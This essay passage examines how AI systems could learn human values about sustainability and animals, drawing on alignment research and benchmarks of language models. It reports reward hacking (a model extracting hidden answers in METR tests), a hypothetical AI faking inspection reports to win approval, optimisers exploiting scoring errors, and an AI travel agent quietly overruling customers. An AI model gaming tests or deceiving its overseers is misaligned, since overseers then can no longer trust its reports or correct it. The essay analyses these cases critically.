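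Critics of the proposal object that evolution also gave people a taste for dominance and loyalty to their own tribe. Supporters answer that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, an intelligent species should treat all of humanity as its tribe. That advice is hard to disagree with, but it comes from thinking about evolved values and correcting them. Where an evolved preference no longer suits modern life, supporters themselves would have the AI consider what people would want if they knew more, much as in Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*.

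### Wanting things that nobody can see

Even a perfectly rational person would be hard to learn from, because people care about things they can't observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little news coverage. He doesn't spot it in the pictures, so he ranks that world as highly as the rest. When mass graves do appear in a picture, he ranks that world low, and the AI concludes that he wants mass killings kept out of the news. Similarly, if people give low ratings to photographs of dead owls, an AI could raise its score either by saving the owls or by removing the bodies before anyone takes a picture.

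The AI could instead describe its plans and ask people to rank them. But then people would have to predict the consequences themselves, and some consequences might not fit their understanding of the world. In 1713, for example, few naturalists believed that a species could die out, so Carlowitz could hardly have told an AI how much weight to give extinction.

Wentworth traces these failures to a single cause. People's values are about things such as trees, other people and happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. People also want the real thing, not just the appearance of it. The *pointers problem* is to say what in the world, if anything, each of these variables corresponds to. "Ghost", unlike "tree", presumably corresponds to nothing, so an AI has no way to help a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

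People's idea of sustainability may also refer to something that doesn't exist. Many people want to preserve the balance of nature, but ecologists have largely given up the idea that an ecosystem left alone settles into a permanent balance. An AI given this goal could try to keep the number of species constant, slow down all change or keep people out, and the people who set the goal might not recognise any of these as what they meant.

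Wentworth argues that an AI has no good way to avoid this problem. If it uses our picture of the world, it will make worse predictions than it could, but a better picture may not include the things we value.

Some values also never affect what a person does. Someone in Oslo might care whether a beetle in Borneo survives but never make a choice that affects it, so an AI that studied only her purchases and travel would not learn that she cares. She could tell the AI if it asked, which is a good reason for it to learn from what people say as well as what they do.

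### Would any intelligent system form the same concepts?

According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, very different learners arrive at many of the same high-level concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. Wentworth thinks that even an alien, for example, would recognise trees. Examining one tree tells you a good deal about the others, so the concept helps anyone predict what they will find in a forest. If the hypothesis held for what people value, developers might be able to look inside a capable AI for the human measure of sustainability and make it the system's objective, instead of building that measure from scratch.

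Language models provide some evidence for shared concepts. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that models trained on different languages come to represent sentences in similar ways. The paper suggests that this is partly because people live in similar surroundings. Many cultures have similar families, for example, so their languages may have similar concepts of a parent. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed a small model, GPT-2, through its training. When it learned a construction, it showed behaviour typical of a whole class of words before behaviour specific to individual words. So a model can learn a general pattern before the particular cases, at least in grammar and word meaning.

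Neither result shows that an alien intelligence would share our values, or even our concept of a parent. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they may agree because that text was similar. Also, the categories Jian and Manning studied were linguistic, and their boundaries don't depend on what anybody cares about.

Some of what goes into sustainability is probably natural in this sense. A cod stock that has crashed behaves differently from a healthy one, and any system that predicts catches needs to distinguish them. But deciding that 900 tonnes is enough and 800 is too few does not itself change how the fish behave, so a system that studied only the fish would not need that boundary.

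An AI that studied people would have a use for knowing what they mean by sustainability. To predict whether villagers will block a logging road, it has to represent what they think is worth keeping, because that is why they would block it. Defenders of natural abstractions therefore expect an AI that predicts people well to contain a fairly good model of human values, even if those values have messy boundaries. Sceptics expect an AI's concepts to match ours best for things like electrons, and much less well where a concept depends on the make-up of the thinker. For example, "easy to understand" might mean little to a machine that never gets tired or confused, except as a fact about humans.

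I think the defenders have the stronger argument about prediction, since facts about humans are what such a system needs. But a logging company could use the same model of the villagers to find a route they won't bother to block.

### Learning the word from its use

Language models learn the word "sustainable" mostly from how people use it, and some philosophers think people learn it in much the same way. Ramsey (2024), in *Sustainability and the Philosophy of Science*, argues that common assumptions about the meaning of concepts limit our understanding of sustainability. He has also argued, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the problem lies in trying to define the word at all. In his view, no definition can settle what the word means or which uses of it are correct. People learn it from examples, in a community that already has standards for using it well. If so, "sustainable" can be vague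 and contested without being meaningless, and its many rival definitions are no cause for concern.

This is good news for value learning, because an AI may be able to do without a definition if people can. Children learn what "unfair" means without one. But a child has much the same needs and feelings as its teachers, which helps it extend their examples to new cases as they would. People also keep correcting the child, whereas the forest classifier stopped learning after 10,000 examples. If ecologists argue about machine beetles for the next ten years and eventually agree, people will use "sustainable forest" a little differently, but the classifier will still follow the earlier usage.

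A model that kept learning from such arguments would be closer to Ramsey's picture. It would still have to tell good uses of the word "sustainable" from bad ones, because companies call harmful policies sustainable, as Connelly complains, and a model trained to predict text must learn to predict that usage too.

### Knowing what people want without wanting it

Language models have already learned a lot from the way people use words. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, at least in text. It also usually did what people meant, not just what they literally said. GPT-4 could have recognized the bad outcomes in older stories about AI, in which a machine that has to get someone's mother out of a burning building might throw her out of it,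 and Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room when he wants it to fill a cauldron.

Barnett thinks developers could use such answers by describing an outcome to a model, asking how good it is and treating the reply as a score. A current model would probably do better than the forest classifier on the machine beetles, because its training data includes many arguments about whether nature matters for its own sake.

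Barnett was addressing people who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They reply that they never doubted a clever AI would understand human values. They thought it would be hard to get the AI to care about those values. Barnett agrees that GPT-4 may not care, but points out that they had also expected trouble in specifying what people value, and that this now looks easier. I think he is right about ordinary cases that people can describe in words.

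A score that is right in ordinary cases may still be unsafe to maximise. Suppose a model wrongly gives top marks to one plan in 10,000. A planner that considers ten plans will almost never find such a mistake, but one that considers a million will find about a hundred, and if few good plans score as highly, it will probably choose one of the mistakes. People also mean different things by "human values". GPT-4's answers are evidence that it knows roughly what people say when asked, but not that it knows what they would want after long reflection, which is closer to what Norton means by a considered preference.

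An AI could understand what its developers wanted from it without caring about it. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes gives the example of contraception. Natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to children. People can understand this and still use contraception, because they never shared evolution's "goal".

Some recent evidence suggests that models don't always act on what they understand. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's tests in June 2026, could very probably have explained why extracting a hidden answer is cheating. But the cheating doesn't reveal the model's goals, if it has any. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to machines too, so the same behaviour fits both a model that is indifferent to the rules and one that tries to follow them but does so badly. Researchers can, however, examine a machine's inner workings far more closely than a forester's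 brain.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current training methods will produce AIs that don't care about what we care about. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay that responds to the book, the concern is that training may leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. The same drives could lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or in unfamiliar situations. The essay agrees that this concern is serious but presents it as less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate capability.

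An AI's capability would matter in a forest too. Suppose ecologists train an AI by approving or rejecting its management plans, and it ends up pursuing approval rather than healthy woods. It may understand exactly what the ecologists are looking for. As long as they inspect the forest themselves and it can't deceive them, it has to look after the beetles to get their approval. If it became able to fake the inspection reports, it could get the same approval even if no beetles survived.

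## Do current language models judge outcomes by human-centred standards?

Language models already answer questions about animals and forests, and companies have begun to let them book trips and run software for people. Researchers can therefore check whether these models have adopted human-centred standards and the biases that come with them. But a model's answers may not predict its actions well. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which they show through choices that require giving something up. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

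### Fur, leather and meat

*Speciesism* is discrimination based on species. *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff and Bossert, 2022) argued that AI systems learn it from data in which speciesist patterns prevail, and that research on fairness in AI had overlooked it. The philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse joined as co-authors for the version published in 2023.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 short statements, such as a remark about loving a new pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They judged the use of animals for fur wrong most often (49%), followed by hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%). This order matches Western custom. There is no obvious biological basis for treating a mink coat differently from a leather jacket, so the models have apparently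 learned a distinction that comes from human values.

The judgement that 34% is too low depends on the benchmark's assumption that wearing leather is wrong. The researchers also didn't ask people about these statements, so the figure can't show whether models are more partial than people are.

Their other tests do include people. On a questionnaire where higher scores mean more speciesism, Americans averaged about 3.6 out of 7, and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue, they nearly always saved one person rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. American adults favoured humans less strongly than the models did, and children aged five to nine much less strongly.

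A third test described a dying human and a dying chimpanzee, with medicine for only one. People favoured the human even when both had the same mental abilities, while the models showed no preference. When the chimpanzee had the greater mental abilities, five of the seven models gave it the medicine. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental ability than to species. A system that ranked living things this way would still give little weight to beetles. However, the question itself drew attention to mental ability, and the models' training data probably included the questionnaires.

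The Animal Harm Benchmark, which Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues presented in 2025, tests for harm in the text that models write. According to Jotautaitė and colleagues, it uses both Reddit questions and synthetic ones. In the second version, another model scores the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less risk to animals. These scores are hard to interpret. In one check, a model played a follower of Descartes who thinks animals are machines and then an opponent of speciesism, but the scores ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.84. Without a role, the same model scored 0.79, although it often recommended animal products without mentioning the animals.

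### How many lives is one life worth?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500. They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would predict each model's choices. The utilities predicted choices better for larger models, whose preferences were more consistent. The largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of cases.

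To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where *U* is the utility of *N* lives, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it outright.

The ratio may suggest a stronger preference than the model has. If two countries have the same *a*, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. A ratio of ten requires a gap of 2.3 between the two values of *b* if *a* is 1, but only 0.23 if *a* is 0.1. A model that barely distinguishes saving one person from saving a hundred can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate from a slight preference. Still, hardly anyone would defend even a slight preference of this kind, and no developer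 is known to have chosen it. A measure that favours some humans over others in this way can still be human-centred, even if it is unfair to most humans.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) includes animals in similar rankings. For Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, saving 60 humans ranked first, saving two humans second and saving 60 orcas third, with one jellyfish and one cockroach at the bottom. This order is human-centred, though it gives some weight to popular animals.

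Mazeika and colleagues say their main method is to ask models for stated preferences. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But those answers are still text rather than actions, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also finds that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment setting. Looking for one set of values in a model may therefore be a mistake.

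Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models weigh the future, by offering them a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o discounted later money *hyperbolically*, as people tend to: its value fell steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a dollar due in a year is worth 62.5 cents today. If its value fell by the same proportion every year, a dollar due in five years would be worth less than 10 cents, but on a hyperbolic curve it could be worth 25. Choices about money over five years are weak evidence of how a model would value forests over a century. A model that did discount forests hyperbolically would give later generations more weight than one that used a constant rate, but it might also keep postponing a sacrifice, as people do.

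### Greener than the average German

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing human-centred against ecocentric attitudes. They put 17 questions from a German government survey to 31 models and compared the answers with those of 2,552 adults surveyed in 2024. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both emotional concern for the environment and beliefs about it, and only four scored below it on both.

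A greener model can be just as human-centred. The questions include whether environmental protection improves everyone's health and quality of life, and whether each of us must leave later generations an environment worth living in. Someone who valued forests only for their use to people could answer yes to both.

The models' answers were less green when they were asked for a price. Most answered that emitting a tonne of CO2 should cost between 50 and 200 euros, whereas the German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300 euros. Eleven models gave prices below about 100 euros, close to the 2025 average of 73 euros for a permit at European auctions. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into the prices. When they asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, a model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was in billions or trillions.

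The answers also changed when the researchers told three models who the user was, for instance a chief financial officer or someone who worked for an environmental group. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved by an average of 1.93 points on the survey's ten-point scales, and GPT-5.2's by 0.74. Claude's shift is large, since the 31 models' usual scores all lay between 6 and 10. A company that asked such a model whether its logging was sustainable might get an answer that repeats its own opinion.

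Models' answers also differ on what sustainability covers. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) cites a finding that models' answers to questions about infrastructure stressed social aspects and often neglected economic and environmental ones. In *The Accuracy, Robustness, and Readability of LLM-Generated Sustainability-Related Word Definitions* (2025), three models defined terms that the IPCC has also defined. The models' definitions varied most for words with several or ambiguous meanings, as one would expect if the models learned the words from people who disagree about what they mean.

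### A lake that can run out of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language model agents share a renewable resource. Depending on the scenario, they fish in the same lake, graze sheep on the same pasture, or own factories that pollute. Cooperation succeeds if the agents keep harvesting without using up the resource.

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. Five agents can then take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month they empty the lake. Most models available in 2024 let the resource collapse.

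Like Carlowitz's rule, GovSim's measure of sustainability is human-relative, because people created it and it serves people. Agents are also penalised for catching too little, since that wastes the lake's economic potential, so an agent that left half the usual catch for herons would look inefficient.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes that agents may fail to predict the long-term consequences of their catch, so a collapse doesn't show that they were indifferent to the future. The remedy it describes is to tell them how much everyone can take before the stock shrinks. Success is also ambiguous, because even a selfish agent has reason to leave fish for next month.

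*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests later models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B, in the same fishery for up to 12 months, in groups of three or five. It varies the relationships between agents, but all agents in a group run on the same model. Each group is scored as a whole, so the fish surviving wouldn't show that any individual agent aimed to preserve them.

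### Booking a bullfight and swerving for a pig

Two recent benchmarks test what models do when acting for someone else. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which a model books an outing for a customer who never mentions animals. One customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Two of the seven options, including a seat at a bullfight, exploit animals, and the other five include a flamenco show.

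Picking at random across all 13 scenarios would avoid animal exploitation 65% of the time, and none of the ten models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided it only 19% of the time. When the system prompt described a travel company that cares about people, animals and places, the rates rose by 48 percentage points on average.

The low rates don't prove that the models gave bulls little weight, because Brazilek and colleagues wrote each scenario so that the harmful option best matched the customer's request. A human travel agent might book the bullfight too, though nobody has yet measured how often. The differences between scenarios are more informative. The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. They tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion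 about it concerned animal welfare. The evidence is thin, with only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that models are most likely to avoid harming the animals people already worry about.

In the second benchmark, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), models harvest corn with tractors. Whenever something blocks the tractor's path, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive on or go around. Going around an animal usually uses 2 extra units of fuel, about 1% of a full tank, and sometimes none. Driving over it uses no extra fuel. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damage the tractor, so the models understood the controls.

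One version of the instructions tells the model that its score depends partly on behaving morally, without defining moral behaviour. The other version does not mention morality.

| Model | Animals run over, morality mentioned | Animals run over, morality not mentioned | Hay bales run over, morality mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
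| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

Most of these models had evidently learned that a moral driver would spare a pig, but they used that knowledge only when the instructions called for it. Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning described a pig as a living creature when the instructions mentioned morality, and as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when they didn't. Even with the moral instruction, removing four lines about how to drive, none of which mentioned animals, cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39% to about 4%. The instruction also made no significant difference to how much corn the models took from the neighbour's field. The researchers suspect that it helps only when a prompt spells out the choice.

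All nine models in the main comparison ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues think the models spare farm animals partly because the animals are worth money. If so, the models' preference is human-relative in that it serves human interests. Earlier models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested seemed to have the opposite bias. They often continued sentences about killing pigs, cows and chickens without objecting, but refused 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. The two results may be consistent, since people are fonder of dogs and dolphins than of pigs, and find pigs more useful than boars.

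The farm benchmark is a game, and many of the models identified it as one in their reasoning. Killing a simulated pig harms nothing, so a model that did it might still brake for a real pig. Actions in one game also don't predict actions in another. For example, of the four models in both benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst in the tractor game.

### What developers ask for

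Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution. According to *Why current language models should align* (2026), by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, it explicitly mentions the welfare of animals and all sentient beings. The group calls this a limited step but thinks it shows that developers can include such interests. This wording extends concern to beings that can feel, but not to ecosystems themselves.

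OpenAI's Model Spec starts from the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This mission names humans as the beneficiaries, although it doesn't stop a model from protecting animals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, mentions risks to non-human welfare but, as Brazilek and colleagues note, doesn't require any particular test for them.

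These texts show what developers and regulators want models to consider, but not how much weight models give those considerations. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which did best of the ten models tested as travel agents, avoided harm to animals no more often than chance until the prompt mentioned the company's values.

### Should models follow prevailing human standards?

Some people would be content for models to treat animals and forests much as most people do. Hundreds of millions of people with different views use these systems, and few of them have asked a software company to settle moral questions such as whether eating lamb is wrong. If a model follows common standards, its users can predict what it will do and complain when it does something else. An AI travel agent that quietly refused to book a legal event involving bulls would be overruling its customer, and a system that regularly did this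 might start to overrule customers on other matters.

Animal Ethics replies that prevailing standards are the problem. People condemn extreme cruelty but accept farming practices that cause intense suffering to vast numbers of animals, often for small benefits to themselves. Models that copy these standards could spread them and make them harder to change, because a system can keep the same aims while human generations replace one another. Jotautaitė and colleagues also worry that models will entrench such attitudes.

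Both sides need to say which human standards they mean, because people's stated preferences also differ from their revealed ones. Tourists tell researchers that they care about animal welfare and then book elephant rides. A model that learned from their bookings would book more rides, while one that learned from surveys might annoy its customers by avoiding rides they want.

Developers can move a model's stated preferences towards a standard they have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played citizens based on US census data. The retraining raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. Because the assembly was simulated, the result does not show that real citizens would have chosen the same preferences.

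The argument for following common standards is strongest when a model advises someone who can ignore the advice, and weaker when a model manages thousands of farms or forests with nobody checking each decision. Even then, common standards would sometimes protect animals better than the models did. Most people would use 1% of a tank of fuel to avoid running over a pig, so the models that drove tractors over every animal fell short of common standards, whether or not those standards are high enough.

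## Would a goal centred on animals or the biosphere avoid the problem?

Developers who think common standards are too low could give an AI a goal that values animals or ecosystems for their own sake. Research on AI and sustainability rarely values them this way. In *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, Owe and Baum found that only 11 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles mention sustainability. In three of those 11, sustainability means keeping the AI system itself going.

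They also classified 82 publications from a Google Scholar search in September 2021. By their reading, 56 attribute intrinsic value only to humans, 10 also attribute it to nonhumans, and 16 are too unclear to classify. Seventy-four specify no time scale, and none specifies how much effort sustainability deserves.

The classification takes some judgement. Owe and Baum count a European Commission statement as valuing all life because it mentions "the basic preconditions for life on our planet", but someone who cared only about people could have written the same words. The human-centred share may therefore be even higher than they found. Their search is five years old, but newer reviews have similar findings. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) reports that only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address nonhuman life, environmental sustainability or ecological systems.

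Several researchers have proposed wider goals. Each had to decide what to count, and their choices differ a good deal.

### A billion years of life from Earth

Owe and Baum think it is a moral error to value only humans, since other animals also feel pleasure and pain and strive to live. They add a principle of equality across time, under which nobody should count for less because of when they live. They argue that someone who didn't know which period they would be born into would want every period to count equally. So an AI should help sustain whatever has intrinsic value into the very distant future.

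In roughly a billion years, the warming and expanding Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. After that, life from Earth can survive only in space, and getting there takes an advanced technological civilisation. Owe and Baum conclude that anyone who cares about the long-term survival of nonhumans should want human civilisation to continue. In the very long run, human-centred and non-human-centred sustainability would then lead to much the same recommendations.

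That would be a welcome result, but the argument values civilisation only as a way to carry life to other planets. If an AI could build and fly the ships by itself, life could escape the Sun without people's help. The argument also protects little of the life that exists now. Most species last only a few million years, so nearly all of today's will be gone long before the Earth becomes too hot. A civilisation could clear every rainforest and still satisfy the argument by later sending some seeds and microbes to another planet. Owe and Baum would object to the clearing because they want to sustain some nonhumans for their own sake, but the argument about the Sun doesn't support that objection.

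Equality across time has large consequences too. Suppose a project makes it one in a million more likely that life lasts another billion years. On average, that adds a thousand years of life, ten times as much as the next century. Owe and Baum call for a major focus on long-term outcomes, though they say this doesn't mean ignoring the present. An AI that applied equality across time literally could justify almost any sacrifice today by pointing to a tiny change in a probability that nobody can check.

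Owe and Baum would prefer to optimise intrinsic value over the long term, a more ambitious goal than sustainability. A society that lived for ever on just enough food, clothing and shelter would be sustainable, but in their view it would have missed a great opportunity. Their goal means expanding into space and filling the universe with whatever is intrinsically valuable. Depending on what that is, an AI might fill other planets with people, contented animals or forests. Owe and Baum leave the choice open and say that they disagree with each other about which nonhumans have intrinsic value. So two people can agree that sustainability shouldn't be human-centred and still want very different things from an AI.

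### An AI that must not harm the biosphere

In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024) is more definite about what should count. He defines the biosphere as all life on Earth, understood as interdependent, and proposes that AI should not harm it. His main argument, meant to persuade even people who care only about humans, is that AI should not harm humans and harming the biosphere harms them, so AI should not harm the biosphere. He compares humanity to an organ, which suffers when the rest of the body does.

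The comparison works for the biosphere as a whole, since people need its oxygen, water and crops, but it works less well for the parts. Owe and Baum point out that some species could go extinct with little effect on human welfare, so the argument gives no reason to protect them. Korecki defines harm as the breaking of natural cycles and destruction on a scale from which living systems can't recover. He doesn't count every death, because animals have to eat. This narrower definition makes it more plausible that harming the biosphere harms humans, but it probably doesn't cover the extinction of a rare beetle.

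Korecki also argues that the biosphere may have moral rights of its own, in which case harming it is wrong whatever it does for us. He admits that an AI acting on this might harm humanity because humanity destroys the biosphere, much like the climate control system that removes people to lower CO2. He answers that humans are part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming the biosphere also protects them. But if death doesn't necessarily harm the biosphere, human deaths don't necessarily harm it either. The biosphere has survived the loss of other species, such as mammoths. To protect people, developers would have to add a separate rule.

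They would also have to define harm. Korecki describes it formally as a significant reduction in the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming", or "more simply" as a reduction in the number of living beings that it can support. He treats these definitions as equivalent, but the same change can count as harm under one and not the other.

Suppose an AI replaces a hectare of rainforest with a pond 30 centimetres deep, full of single-celled algae. The forest had about 500 sizeable trees, along with a great many smaller plants and insects. With a million algae in every millilitre, the pond holds 3,000 trillion of them. If each cell counts as a living being, the hectare now supports far more living beings, so the AI has done no harm. But the monkeys and orchids are gone, along with everything that might have evolved from them, so by the other definition the AI has done a great deal of harm.

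Both definitions are less factual than they look. Korecki doesn't say what counts as one living being. If bacteria count, the result depends mostly on how many soil bacteria survive under the water, because a hectare of forest soil contains far more bacteria than the pond contains algae. Future possibilities are no easier to count. All land plants descend from green algae, so in half a billion years the pond might give rise to a new kind of forest. To prefer the rainforest, the AI needs either a time limit or a reason to value monkeys more than the life that might evolve in the pond.

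Korecki hopes that AI can learn more from nature. Researchers already use machine learning to study the calls of sperm whales, and he imagines asking animals what they want. That would help, but species have conflicting interests. Sperm whales eat squid, for example, so the two would probably disagree about how many squid there should be. He also suggests building AI whose body depends on the biosphere, so that it has no incentive to destroy it. The dependence would have to be very broad, because a machine that ran on firewood would have the same reason as Carlowitz to look after trees but none to protect other species, such as owls.

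Towards the end of the paper, Korecki considers whether people can ever leave the human point of view. He bases his argument on a human-centred perspective informed by how much people depend on other life. This is a reasonable place to start, and people can value things other than people. But it means he didn't derive the goal from the biosphere.

### Planetary stability "for the benefit of humankind"

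*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) defines Earth alignment as aligning the development and use of AI with planetary stability and stewardship, explicitly "for the benefit of humankind". It sets three criteria for strong alignment. AI should speed up, or at least not obstruct, the move to production and consumption within the planetary boundaries. People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, without power concentrating in a few hands. AI should also support social cohesion, trust and reliable information, because societies need these to take long-term decisions.

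The principle is a guide for governments, companies and investors, not an objective to put into a machine. A government could use it to class AI systems as high risk if they foreseeably threatened the planet's stability. Software that helped companies extract more oil would count as badly aligned even if its data centre ran on solar power.

Looking at the whole planet has a clear advantage over looking at one product. Pérez-Ortiz, who wants AI researchers to treat ecological limits as design constraints from the start, gives the example of self-driving cars. The software drives efficiently, which cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average. But cheap and easy travel encourages people to travel more, and over the full life cycle self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones. A developer who measured only emissions per mile would miss the effect of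 the extra travel and judge the cars a success.

Earth alignment uses the planetary boundaries as its measure, so it inherits their Holocene baseline and their judgement of acceptable risk. Gaffney and colleagues didn't choose those, but they did choose stability as the goal. The article came out of a workshop convened by the US National Academy of Sciences, Nobel Prize Outreach and Microsoft, and Luers, one of the article's main writers, works for Microsoft. This shows that a fairly small group of people proposed the principle, as one would expect of any such principle, but none of it makes the principle wrong.

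The Exponential Roadmap Initiative, which Gaffney co-founded, says that AI must align with planetary stability and "not just human values". That is an odd way to describe a principle whose stated purpose is to benefit humankind. The organisation also sums up the principle as a requirement to halve emissions every decade, a figure that isn't among the three criteria. It is a good target, since three such decades would cut emissions by seven eighths, but it is also a proxy. An AI that pursued it alone could plant fast-growing timber in place of an old wood.

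Animals could also be miserable on a stable planet. Beef causes far more emissions per kilogram than chicken, so an AI given the goal of keeping food production within planetary boundaries might advise people to switch from beef to chicken. It takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one steer, and most of them would live in crowded sheds. The boundaries measure carbon, land and nitrogen, but not the chickens' welfare.

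*Environmental alignment for artificial intelligence* (2025), a short report, proposes that AI systems' behaviour should be consistent with the health of the biosphere "including but beyond humans". This sounds less human-centred than Earth alignment, but the report leaves open which goals an AI should have, so the wider wording doesn't yet settle what an AI should do about the chickens.

### What would a squirrel want if it knew more?

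A goal that starts from individual animals would count the chickens. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret builds such a goal by changing Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, a superintelligent AI works out what humans alive today would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then tries to bring it about. Sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV) does the same for every being that can feel, which might one day include digital minds.

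The AI would build a detailed model of each mind and improve the model, not the actual animal. It would then look for preferences that the improved minds share. Moret accepts that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after being improved this way. He replies that people couldn't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that the AI would help people and squirrels in the same way. But "knowing more" is easier to apply to a person who already wonders what she ought to want. If a squirrel came to understand ecology and population ethics, it isn't clear how far its wishes would still be a squirrel's, and the designers would have to decide which changes count as improvements.

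Moret, following Baum, thinks we cannot leave it to the AI to decide whether squirrels count. Before an AI can find out what everybody wants, it must already have some rule for who "everybody" is, how to identify their wishes and how to combine them. His own rule is to include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because even a small chance of harming someone is worse than none.

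The rule for combining wishes could matter even more. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person. Suppose the AI simply adds up wishes, gives ants a 1% chance of feeling anything and, if they do, counts an ant's wishes at a thousandth of a person's. The ants then outweigh humanity by 25 to 1. If it counts an ant's wishes at a millionth of a person's instead, humanity outweighs the ants by 40 to 1. Moret doesn't specify such weights, and studying ants more closely wouldn't reveal the right ones unless it could uncover truths about value.

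The AI needs a separate rule for future beings, because if it had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create trillions of digital minds with one very simple wish and grant it. Moret avoids this by having the AI count only the beings that exist at each moment and add new ones when they come into existence. But this fits poorly with sustainability. When the AI decides whether to use up a fish stock, it doesn't count the wishes of people and seals who will be born in a century. It considers their interests only as far as the extrapolated wishes of those alive now take them into account.

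Yudkowsky has objected that animals' wishes might lead to results we wouldn't like, since a stoat, for example, wants to kill birds. Moret answers that the birds' wishes would count too, and that a victim's wish not to suffer terribly is about the strongest there is. He is probably right that the stoats' wishes wouldn't prevail. But the same reasoning suggests that the AI might try to end predation, which would transform nearly every ecosystem on Earth. The ecosystems themselves wouldn't count in the AI's decision, because they have no wishes.

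SCEV can therefore conflict sharply with other non-human-centred goals. Owe and Baum want life from Earth to survive by settling in space. Moret thinks it plausible that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, so he counts spreading wild animals to other planets among the ways a superintelligence could cause astronomical suffering.

He is also unsure whether anyone should try to implement SCEV. An AI built to care about digital minds might create vast numbers of them and fail to notice that they suffer, whereas an AI with a less ambitious goal might never create them. Trying to include animals could also provoke a backlash from people who want only humans to count, which might leave the animals worse off.

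### Poisoning rats to save a seabird

People already face a conflict of this kind on islands where ships once brought rats. *Rats*, an article in Maclean's, reports that a single rat has been known to hoard up to 150 dead auklets (small seabirds), most of which rot. Conservationists often respond by dropping poison over the whole island.

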